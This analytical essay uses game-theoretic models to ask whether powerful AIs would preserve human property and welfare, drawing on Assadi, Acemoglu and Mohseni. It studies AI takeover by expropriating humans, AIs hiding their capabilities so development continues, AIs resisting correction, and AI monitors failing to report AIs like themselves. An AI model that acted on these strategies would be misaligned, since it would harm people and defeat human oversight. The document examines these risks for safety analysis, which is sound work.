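Assadi discusses objections of this kind in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP. The host, Daniel Filan, suggests that AIs could safely exclude everyone who produces nothing and keep everyone who produces something. Assadi replies that an AI that is useful now will probably become obsolete one day. It will then be in the same position as the humans, still owning its savings but no longer useful. An AI that expects this has a reason to oppose any rule that lets those who are useful take the property of those who aren't.

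This reply works only if AIs keep improving long after they overtake people, and an obsolete AI still cares about what it owns. An AI that could always upgrade itself would have less to fear. Assadi answers that people might be able to upgrade themselves too, but Filan thinks this would be harder for people, because engineers can design AIs to be easy to upgrade.

Some AIs might be so capable that they never expect to become obsolete. Assadi thinks they would still have to consider the weaker AIs that work for them. In Filan's example, the strongest AIs make up 60% of the workforce and weaker ones 40%. If the strongest rob the humans, the weaker AIs may go on strike or demand higher wages because they expect to be next. Suppose the robbery gains the strongest AIs 5 units and the weaker AIs normally produce 40 units for them. The strongest AIs end up worse off if the weaker AIs' reaction loses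 them more than an eighth of that output.

The strongest AIs might avoid a strike by destroying the weaker AIs and running copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi gives two reasons why this might not benefit them. The weaker AIs could wreck the computers first, and small, cheap AIs may always be the best choice for simple, repetitive work, so the strongest would have to build them again. Both are reasons to spare weaker AIs, and they protect humans only if the weaker AIs see the robbery of humans as a threat to themselves.

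The comparison with animals is central to this disagreement. Assadi follows the researcher Katja Grace, who argues that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't communicate with them. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, if someone could explain the job and the pay. AIs can communicate with humans, so this barrier doesn't apply. Assadi adds that Amazon doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though he may not understand its contracts or software. But police and courts stronger than Amazon protect him, and the two sides dispute whether anything would protect humans that is stronger than the AIs that might rob them.

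The historical evidence is also inconclusive. Assadi points out that conquerors have rarely taken everything. Some Indian royal houses, for example, kept their lands throughout British rule. He thinks total expropriation is most likely when a much stronger society suddenly meets a weaker one with which it shares no legal system, as when Europeans reached Tasmania. AIs that developed inside the human economy would be in a different situation.

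The Cherokees are a difficult case for Assadi. They had treaties with the United States, had taken up modern farming and had a government similar to the American one, but Andrew Jackson's administration removed them from their land anyway. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because it gave other tribes less reason to trust American offers. He may be right, but the risk of losing their trust didn't stop the United States.

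Filan raises a related worry, that one robbery could set off others. Suppose each AI has a 0.5% chance of robbing humans, even though it would be better off if it didn't. With 100 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one robs humans is about 39%. After the first robbery, the others have less of a norm left to protect. Assadi replies that AIs might police one another, since each has an interest in stopping that first robbery.

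An AI also has less reason to fear being robbed next if the line between humans and AIs is so obvious that everyone can see the robbery will stop there. Assadi expects many kinds of AI to work in organizations that also include people, which would make the line less obvious. He warns that denying rights to all AIs would make the line clearer, by giving them a common grievance against humans.

### A model in which anyone can be next

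*Coalition Formation in Nondemocracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2007) studies a society in which nobody can make binding political promises. Each player has a fixed amount of power. Any group with more than half of the current coalition's power can expel the rest, and it can then split again in the same way. The players foresee this, so nobody helps to expel others if they would later be expelled themselves. A coalition lasts if no group inside it could both expel the others and hold together afterwards.

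Suppose AI 1 has a power of 100, AI 2 has 98, AI 3 has 95 and the human bloc has 4. The total is 297, so a group needs more than 148.5 to expel the others, which no player has alone.

Any two of the AIs together have enough power to expel everyone else, but no pair lasts. If AI 2 and AI 3 do this, AI 2 then has 98 of the remaining 193, which is more than half, so it can expel AI 3. AI 3 foresees this and refuses to take part. The weaker member of any other pair has the same problem.

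A coalition of three lasts if its strongest member has less than half of the coalition's power. Two members could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would refuse because it would be the next one expelled.

| Coalition | Total power | Half of the total | Power of the strongest member | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 1, AI 2 and AI 3 | 293 | 146.5 | 100 | Yes |
| AI 1, AI 2 and humans | 202 | 101 | 100 | Yes |
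| AI 1, AI 3 and humans | 199 | 99.5 | 100 | No |
| AI 2, AI 3 and humans | 197 | 98.5 | 98 | Yes |

Each of the three lasting coalitions has enough power to expel the remaining player, so all four can't stay together. Suppose the members of a ruling coalition divide all the resources in proportion to their power. Each player then prefers the lasting coalition with the least total power among those that include it, because its own share is largest there. AI 2 would get 33% in the coalition of three AIs, 48.5% with AI 1 and the humans, and 49.7% with AI 3 and the humans. AI 3 and the humans also do best in that last coalition, so the three expel AI 1, the strongest player, and the humans get about 2% of the resources.

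AI 2 and AI 3 could easily overpower the humans. They don't, because AI 3 would be next. Assadi relies on the same fear, but here it comes from the balance of power and doesn't require respect for precedent.

Now suppose the humans' power is only 1. Their coalition with AI 2 and AI 3 then has a total power of 197 − 3 = 194. AI 2 has 98, which is more than half, so it could expel the other two members. AI 1 could do the same in a coalition with the humans and either of the other AIs. The only lasting coalition of three is therefore the three AIs, and they expel the humans because together they have more than half of the total power.

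The rule behind both results is simple. Two AIs and the humans can last together only if the weaker AI and the humans outweigh the stronger AI, which means

human power > power of the stronger AI − power of the weaker AI.

The gap in power is 2 between AI 1 and AI 2, 3 between AI 2 and AI 3, and 5 between AI 1 and AI 3. Humans with a power of 4 can balance AI 2 against AI 3, but with a power of 1 they can't balance any pair.

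| Human power | Coalition that lasts |
|---|---|
| 1 | AI 1, AI 2 and AI 3 |
| 2.5 | AI 1, AI 2 and humans |
| 4 | AI 2, AI 3 and humans |
| 50 | AI 2, AI 3 and humans |
| 150 | AI 1, AI 2 and AI 3 |
| 300 | Humans alone |

More power doesn't always help. With a power of 150, humans are the strongest player but have less than half of the total, and the three AIs get larger shares by expelling them. AI 1 has the same problem when humans have a power of 4. In later work on juntas, Acemoglu and colleagues found that members may try to reduce their own power to keep their place. If AI 1 could credibly cut its power from 100 to 96, it would take AI 2's place in the coalition with AI 3 and the humans.

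Weaker AIs might also keep humans as a reserve against a rival that is still growing. Suppose AI 1's power grows from 100 to 195. AI 2 and AI 3 have only 193 between them, so without the humans, AI 1 can expel both. With the humans' 4 units, they have 197 and can expel AI 1. This is close to Assadi's argument about obsolescence, since AI 2 and AI 3 protect humans because they expect to fall behind. But if the humans had a power of only 1, the total would be 194, which is too little to expel AI 1, and AI 2 and AI 3 would not have this reason to keep them.

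The number of AIs matters too. Suppose two more AIs join, with powers of 93 and 91. Any three of the five AIs then have more than half of the total power and can last by themselves, while two AIs and the humans no longer have enough power to expel the rest. The three weakest AIs form the ruling coalition, and they would exclude humans even if humans had a power of 80 instead of 4. So AIs that don't trust one another at all may still exclude humans, as long as they are evenly matched.

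The model's result could change if players could gain power by seizing property, if expelled players could return, or if fighting harmed the winners. If humans could do serious damage while being expelled, the AIs might keep them even when human power didn't decide which side would win.

### If AIs can make binding promises to one another

Humans with a power of 4 were safe because AI 2 couldn't promise to keep AI 3. If it could, perhaps because AI 3 can inspect AI 2's mind, the two AIs would expel AI 1 and the humans together. AI 2's share would rise from 49.7% to 50.8% and AI 3's from 48.2% to 49.2%, and humans would get nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues similarly found that the smallest winning coalition forms when institutions are strong, while weak institutions lead to a ruling coalition larger than it needs to be to win.

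The two sides disagree about how well AIs could bind themselves to agreements. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to find ways to do it because the benefits would be enormous. Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than people do, but not perfectly. He points out that even rational players fail to reach agreements when they have private information or can't commit their future selves. Sharing source code may not help much, because neural networks are hard to understand even for the AIs that run on them. If two AIs build a third to enforce their agreement, one of them could hide a back door in it.

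If AI 3 keeps the humans, it gets 48.2% for certain. If it helps to expel them, it gets 49.2% if AI 2 keeps its promise and nothing if AI 2 breaks it. AI 3 should therefore help only if it is at least 98% sure that AI 2 will keep its promise. The humans hold about 2% of the coalition's power, so this is the same rule as before, that AI 3 keeps them if its risk of being expelled next is larger than their share.

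This helps Assadi's argument, because AIs could be very good at coordinating and still not reach 98% certainty. But 98% is well short of perfect knowledge of another mind, and two AIs that had worked together for years might reach it without inspecting each other. If humans had a smaller share, AI 3 would need to be more certain, but humans with so little power could tip the balance only between AIs that were almost equal.

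Assadi accepts that AIs with no coordination problems would have no reason to preserve property rights. In the AXRP interview, he puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10% if AIs receive property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He thinks the main danger is a single AI, or a well-coordinated society of AIs, that quickly outgrows the rest of the economy. These are personal estimates, and someone who expected AIs to make binding commitments easily would put the risk with property rights much higher.

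If AI 2 and AI 3 make a binding promise to each other, AI 1 loses everything along with the humans, so it has good reason to want a law that protects all four players. But AI 1 and the humans have only 104 of the 297 units of power, so they can't enforce such a law against the other two. Fear of exclusion protects humans only if the humans and the AIs that still fear exclusion are together strong enough to stop the other AIs.

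## What could preserve a human share once humans add nothing?

If humans add nothing to any coalition, own nothing that the AIs can't take, and are too weak to decide which AIs prevail in a conflict, the most they can get in a stable division is zero. They might still receive a share if the AIs made a binding promise while humans had something to offer, or if some AIs want humans to do well.

### Why an agreement can be stable today and fail tomorrow

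A promise to humans has to last from a time when they are useful to a time when they aren't. Suppose the players produce something today and again tomorrow, and humans add a lot today but nothing tomorrow:

| | Today | Tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| AIs alone | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Humans alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If the players have to decide today whether to stay together for both days, only the two-day totals matter, and humans can get anything from 10 to 60. Suppose everyone agrees that humans get 25 each day. The AIs get 150 in total, more than the 140 they could make alone, so nobody leaves today. But tomorrow the AIs can make 100 alone and the agreement gives them only 75, so they leave and humans end up with 25 instead of 50.

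*Core concepts for Dynamic TU Games* (Kranich, Perea and Peters, 2005) compares several definitions of the core for games like this. The classical core assumes that coalitions can leave only at the start. The strong sequential core lets them leave at any date, as long as they then stay out. In our example, every division in the strong sequential core gives humans nothing tomorrow, but some give them as much as 60 today. Humans could therefore ask for payment in advance and live on their savings, if the AIs couldn't take the savings.

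The two definitions differ because the AIs can't bind themselves today to what they will do tomorrow. *Cooperation Under Incomplete Contracting* (Habis and Herings, 2009) studies the same problem in an economy with incomplete markets, where players can make some binding commitments about the future but not others.

An agreement can sometimes last without a binding promise because those who leave it would lose something later. *On the Core of Dynamic Cooperative Games* (Lehrer and Scarsini, 2012) gives an example in which any majority can take the whole prize at every date, so the core of each date's game is empty. A long-term agreement can still be stable, because a majority's future prizes shrink quickly if it leaves. This doesn't help humans who add nothing, since the AIs lose nothing later by leaving them out.

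Distrust among the AIs can also hold an agreement together. Suppose the three AIs can make 100 together both today and tomorrow, while any pair can make 40 today and 80 tomorrow. With humans, the group can make 110 today and 130 tomorrow. An agreement gives the AIs 70 today and 120 tomorrow, or 190 in total, and humans get the other 50. If the three AIs left today and stayed together, they could make 200. But tomorrow some pair would break away to make 80 rather than divide 100 among all three, so the three would make only 180 in total, less than the agreement gives them.

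Lehrer and Scarsini call an agreement credible if every departure that threatens it would itself fall apart in this way. Ray showed that ignoring such departures leaves the core unchanged in games played once. In games played over time, ignoring them can change the core. Here it lets humans keep 50, although the AIs could get 200 of the 240 on their own, which would otherwise limit humans to 40. But this works only because humans still add 30 tomorrow, without which there would not be the 120 that keeps the AIs together.

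### A bargain over whether to go on

Humans may be able to insist on a promise of a future share if they can stop AI development while they are still useful. Suppose the economy yields 100, humans get 30 of it, and they can stop development at that point. If they let development continue, the economy will yield 1,000, but the AIs will be able to produce 998 without humans, so humans will get at most 2.

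Without a binding promise, humans refuse, because they get 30 by refusing and only 2 by agreeing. The AIs keep their 70, and total output is 900 units lower than if humans had agreed. If the AIs can bind themselves to give humans an amount p afterwards, humans gain when p is more than 30. The AIs keep 1,000 − p, which is more than 70 when p is less than 930. Any promise between 30 and 930 therefore benefits both sides.

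The AIs will want to break a promise to give humans a share. If they promise humans 100, they keep 900, but they can make 998 alone once the change is complete. The penalty for breaking the promise must therefore exceed 98. For a promise of 31, it only has to exceed 29, so humans who doubt the enforcement may be wise to ask for less.

They might be tempted to accept a large but doubtful promise instead, but this could put lives at risk. A 10% chance of receiving 500 units and a 90% chance of receiving 2 is worth 51.8 on average, well above 30. But if humanity needs 12 units to keep everyone alive, accepting that promise means a 90% chance that some people die.

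Mohseni proves a general version of the argument for promises. If the AI can commit in advance to a later human share, humans stop development only when no later share would make one side better off without making the other worse off. Without that commitment, they stop whenever they expect to end up with less than they have now. If they would stop at some level of AI independence and bargaining power, they would also stop at any higher level.

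Humans also need to know when to stop AI development. In the example, the AIs gain 928 if development continues, so they have a strong reason to seem less capable than they are. In Mohseni's model, a highly capable AI hides its abilities if it loses less by hiding than the value of continued development multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. This holds only if highly capable AIs are rare enough that humans continue development when an AI looks weak. With a 50% chance of detection, the AIs in our example would give up as much as 464 to hide. An AI that cares about humans has the same reason to hide if it wants development to continue, so concealment doesn't prove bad intentions. Mohseni advises against basing the decision to stop on measured capability alone.

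### Who would enforce the promise?

While humans still contribute something, they can punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate further. Once they add nothing, they need another way to enforce the promise. They could build a device that damages the AIs' equipment if payments stop, but the AIs might find a way around it. Other AIs might enforce the promise, but only if they thought that breaking it would set a precedent that made their own contracts less safe.

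Laws have the same problem. Mohseni argues that once humans have no leverage, the enforcer must be either another AI, whose attitude to humans then matters, or a constraint inside the AI that made the promise. He counts such a constraint as a form of alignment, meaning that the AI's goals take account of what is good for humans. Humans therefore still need an AI they can trust, but a promise might reduce how many AIs they have to trust. An AI built only to enforce one payment might also be easier to check than one that runs an economy.

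Timing matters because humans have to bargain for the terms of a promise. In our example, they can ask for up to 930 before the change but only 2 after it. Mohseni therefore recommends building commitment devices while humans can still stop development.

### An AI that wants humans to do well

An AI that values human welfare changes what coalitions are worth, even if humans produce nothing. Suppose an AI can make 40 units alone and values each of the first 10 units that humans receive as much as 3 units for itself. Working alone, it would give humans 10 and keep 30, which would satisfy it as much as having 60 for itself. The coalition of the AI and the humans is therefore worth 60 to the AI, although they produce only 40 together, so by this measure humans are no longer null players.

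AI 2, which doesn't care about humans, can still leave and make 50. Every stable division must give it at least that much, so AI 1 and the humans can have at most 50 between them. If we write B for all the AIs that don't care, and measure worths in output, humans can get at most

v(N) − v(B).

This is the same ceiling as before, except that only the AIs that don't care about humans threaten to leave. If AI 2 could make 95 alone, humans could get at most 5, no matter how much AI 1 cared about them.

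Mohseni calculates how much a single AI would have to care if it needed nothing from humans and had all the bargaining power. The AI puts a weight of α on human welfare and 1 − α on its own output, where α is between 0 and 1. If humans get a share x of all resources, its payoff is

(1 − α) × κ(1 − x) + α × u(x),

where κ is the AI's output per unit of resources and u(x) is human welfare. Giving humans a little more costs the AI (1 − α)κ per unit. It also brings the AI α × u′, where u′ is what humans gain from one more unit. As humans receive more, each extra unit helps them less, and the AI stops giving when the gain no longer covers the cost. Humans end up better off than before AI only if the AI would still want to give them more once they had reached their old level of welfare:

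α × u′ > (1 − α) × κ, which means α > κ/(κ + u′).

We can calculate u′ from the human welfare function in Mohseni's calculations, u(x) = 1 − e^(−sx), where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, s is 1 and humans have all the resources, so their welfare is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If AI raises s to 10, a tenth of the resources gives them the same welfare. At that share, u′ is 10/e, or about 3.68. For κ = 10, the required weight is 10/(10 + 3.68), or about 0.73.

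| AI's output per unit, κ | Required weight if s stays at 10 | Required weight if s rises with κ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.965 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.73 |

At κ = 10 and s = 10, an AI with a weight of 0.95 gives humans about 29% of all resources, far more than the 10% they need to match life before AI. At κ = 1,000, it gives up 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 for each unit it gives humans, while even the first unit brings it only 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. It therefore chooses to give them nothing, and they get only what they could keep without an agreement. The AI cares about humans as much as before, but its other uses for the resources are now much more valuable.

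The required weights depend on the units. If we counted the AI's output in hundreds, a κ of 1,000 would become 10 and the required weight would fall to 0.73, with no change in the AI's behavior. Mohseni therefore claims only that the required weight approaches 1 as κ grows and human productivity doesn't keep up, which is true in any fixed units.

Giving humans more bargaining power wouldn't help much. Mohseni shows that any agreement that leaves both sides better off than they would be apart requires a human bargaining weight above κx_h/(κx_h + b), where x_h is the share that restores humans' old welfare and b is that welfare level. With s = 10, this minimum is about 0.61 at κ = 10 and 0.994 at κ = 1,000.

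The AI might also care about a measurable stand-in for human welfare, such as reported satisfaction. Suppose only half of the stand-in's value depends on actual welfare and the rest is fixed. By Mohseni's formula, an AI with a weight of 0.8 then behaves as if the weight were 0.67. At κ = 10, it would appear to care enough but would leave humans worse off than before.

If an AI cares enough about humans, they can let development continue without a promise. But moderate care may make them more reluctant. Mohseni gives an example in which κ rises from 2 to 100, and varies the AI's later independence and bargaining power. Humans stop development, even though both sides lose by it, in 65% of cases if the AI doesn't care about them, in 86% if the weight it gives them is 0.8, and in none if the weight is 0.998 or more. An AI with a weight of 0.8 treats humans so well at first that they have more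 to lose. If humans in our two-period example were getting 90 instead of 30, they would refuse any promise below 90.

### Do AIs always want more?

The last two columns of the table differ because of what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. It holds that as AI becomes more capable, the value of an extra unit of resources to the AI grows without limit relative to its value to humans at their old level of welfare. Part of the case for the premise is that almost any open-ended goal benefits from more resources. But the premise also assumes that the value of resources rises faster with capability for the AI than for humans, which is harder to defend.

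The premise can fail because human productivity keeps pace, as in the last column, or because the AI's goal has a limit. An AI that wants to run one factory perfectly may have no use for most of the world's energy. Of Mohseni's 16,384 combinations of assumptions, about 42% required a weight of at least 0.9 when the value of the AI's output grew with capability. When he ran the same combinations without that growth, none required a weight that high, though most still required the AI to care somewhat.

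*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) builds on Salib and Goldstein's work to propose legal rights for AIs. In the discussion under the post, Barnett argues that as humans lose influence, AIs can harm them more easily but have less reason to. He compares humans in that position to hunter-gatherers, who almost never interfere with anyone else's plans because they don't run the world's governments. If they did, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

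This is a good reply to the fear that AIs would remove humans as an obstacle, but a weaker one if the AIs want what humans have. People usually clear forests for the land or timber, and rarely because the animals there are a threat. Barnett considers this comparison but expects humans to do better than animals, for much the same reasons as Assadi. He suggests that people might stay competitive by uploading their minds to computers.

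Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replies in the same discussion that AIs that don't care about humans could all gain by agreeing to take what humans own. Humans could offer a deal to avoid a fight, but the terms would get worse for them as the AIs had less to lose from fighting. Barnett answers that even then humans could still retire comfortably, and would probably be better off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would create so much new value. He acknowledges that he hasn't fully defended this view. In our two-period example, the economy grows tenfold, but what humans get still falls from 30 to 2 because nothing makes the AIs share the gain.

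Mohseni accepts part of the objection. If an AI can get everything it wants without taking anything from humans, they can keep what they had before AI even if it doesn't care about them. He also agrees that an AI with a limited goal would have little reason to harm humans who cared only about consumption. But humans may also want to be able to correct the AI, which an AI with even a limited goal may resist. He shows that the AI then needs a weight of at least

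ρg/(ρg + c),

where c is the weight humans put on control, ρ is the chance that they would use full control to correct the AI, and g measures how far the AI achieves its goal, from 0 to 1. Suppose c is 0.5 and g is 1. If ρ is 0.1, the required weight is about 0.17, but if ρ is 0.9, it is about 0.64. The more likely humans are to correct the AI, the more it has to care about them to allow it. The required weight doesn't grow with capability, so this reason for alignment is less demanding than the one based on insatiable goals.

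The disagreement therefore depends heavily on what future AIs want, which nobody knows. Developers may be able to influence those wants, and Mohseni lists making AI goals satiable as one thing to work on while humans still have leverage. If an AI's wants had a firm limit well below the available resources, even slight concern for humans could be enough for it to provide for them.

### Leaving it to the other AIs

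When several AIs care about humans, a gift to humans from any one of them benefits them all. Human welfare is then what economists call a public good, and each AI would rather another gave. Mohseni proves that in this case an AI gives only if every AI that cares more has already given everything it has.

Suppose κ and s are both 10, AI 1 puts a weight of 0.9 on human welfare, and AI 2 puts a weight of 0.8 on it. If AI 1 had all the resources, it would give humans 22% of them, and AI 2 would give 14%. If each AI has half the resources instead, AI 1 still gives humans 22% of the total, and AI 2 gives nothing because humans already have more than the 14% it would have chosen.

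AI 2 then has more left to invest. If AIs grow in proportion to what they keep, AI 1, the more generous one, becomes an ever smaller part of the economy and has less and less influence on what humans receive. When it holds only 10% of the resources, it gives them all to humans, AI 2 adds 4%, and humans get 14%.

Humans in this example still do better than before AI, because both AIs' weights are above the required 0.73. If AI 2's weight were 0.7, it would top up the human share only to about 8.5%, and humans would eventually fall below the 10% they need. Mohseni shows that this can happen even if most AIs care a great deal. If any AI that holds resources has a weight at or below the threshold for a single AI, humans' share eventually falls to or below the level that restores their old welfare.

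AIs that give nothing at all grow even faster, unless something holds them back. Mohseni models a population in which most AIs leave humans a share x of their resources and a few leave nothing. Monitors catch an AI of the second kind with probability q and take a fraction σ of its resources. The AIs that give nothing spread if

σ × q < x.

If the other AIs give 10% of their resources and an AI caught giving nothing loses half of its own, monitors must catch at least 20% of the AIs that give nothing for the penalty to deter them. Instead of a fine, a developer could retire the AI, or customers could stop using it.

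The monitors may themselves be AIs, and those that give nothing to humans may not report others like themselves. Suppose monitors would catch 80% of the AIs that give nothing if every monitor were reliable, and that the monitors are a cross-section of the AI population. As AIs that give nothing become more common, detection gets worse, and past a certain point they take over:

| Share that the other AIs leave to humans | Proportion of AIs giving nothing beyond which they take over |
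|---|---|
| 10% | 75% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 40% or more | Any |

An AI that gives humans nothing gains the most where other AIs give a lot, so the most generous populations are the easiest for such an AI to take over. Humans might therefore keep a small share more reliably than a large one, just as a small promise is more likely to be honored.

Selection can work quickly. Mohseni considers an illustrative path on which AI becomes steadily more capable and independent. If the mix of AIs stays fixed, average human welfare falls below its pre-AI level three-quarters of the way along. If AIs that keep more for themselves spread fast, welfare falls below that level less than a third of the way along, even though four-fifths of the AIs start with a weight of at least 0.99.

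These results assume that AIs compete and grow roughly as firms or organisms do. But developers who choose which AIs to copy could favour the ones that treat humans well, much as farmers breed docile animals. Mohseni treats this as another kind of sanction, so it works only while developers can tell which AIs treat humans well and customers don't prefer the others. He recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. Those monitors could be people, but the AIs they were looking for would have good reason to hide what they were, and might be much better at hiding it than people were at detecting it.
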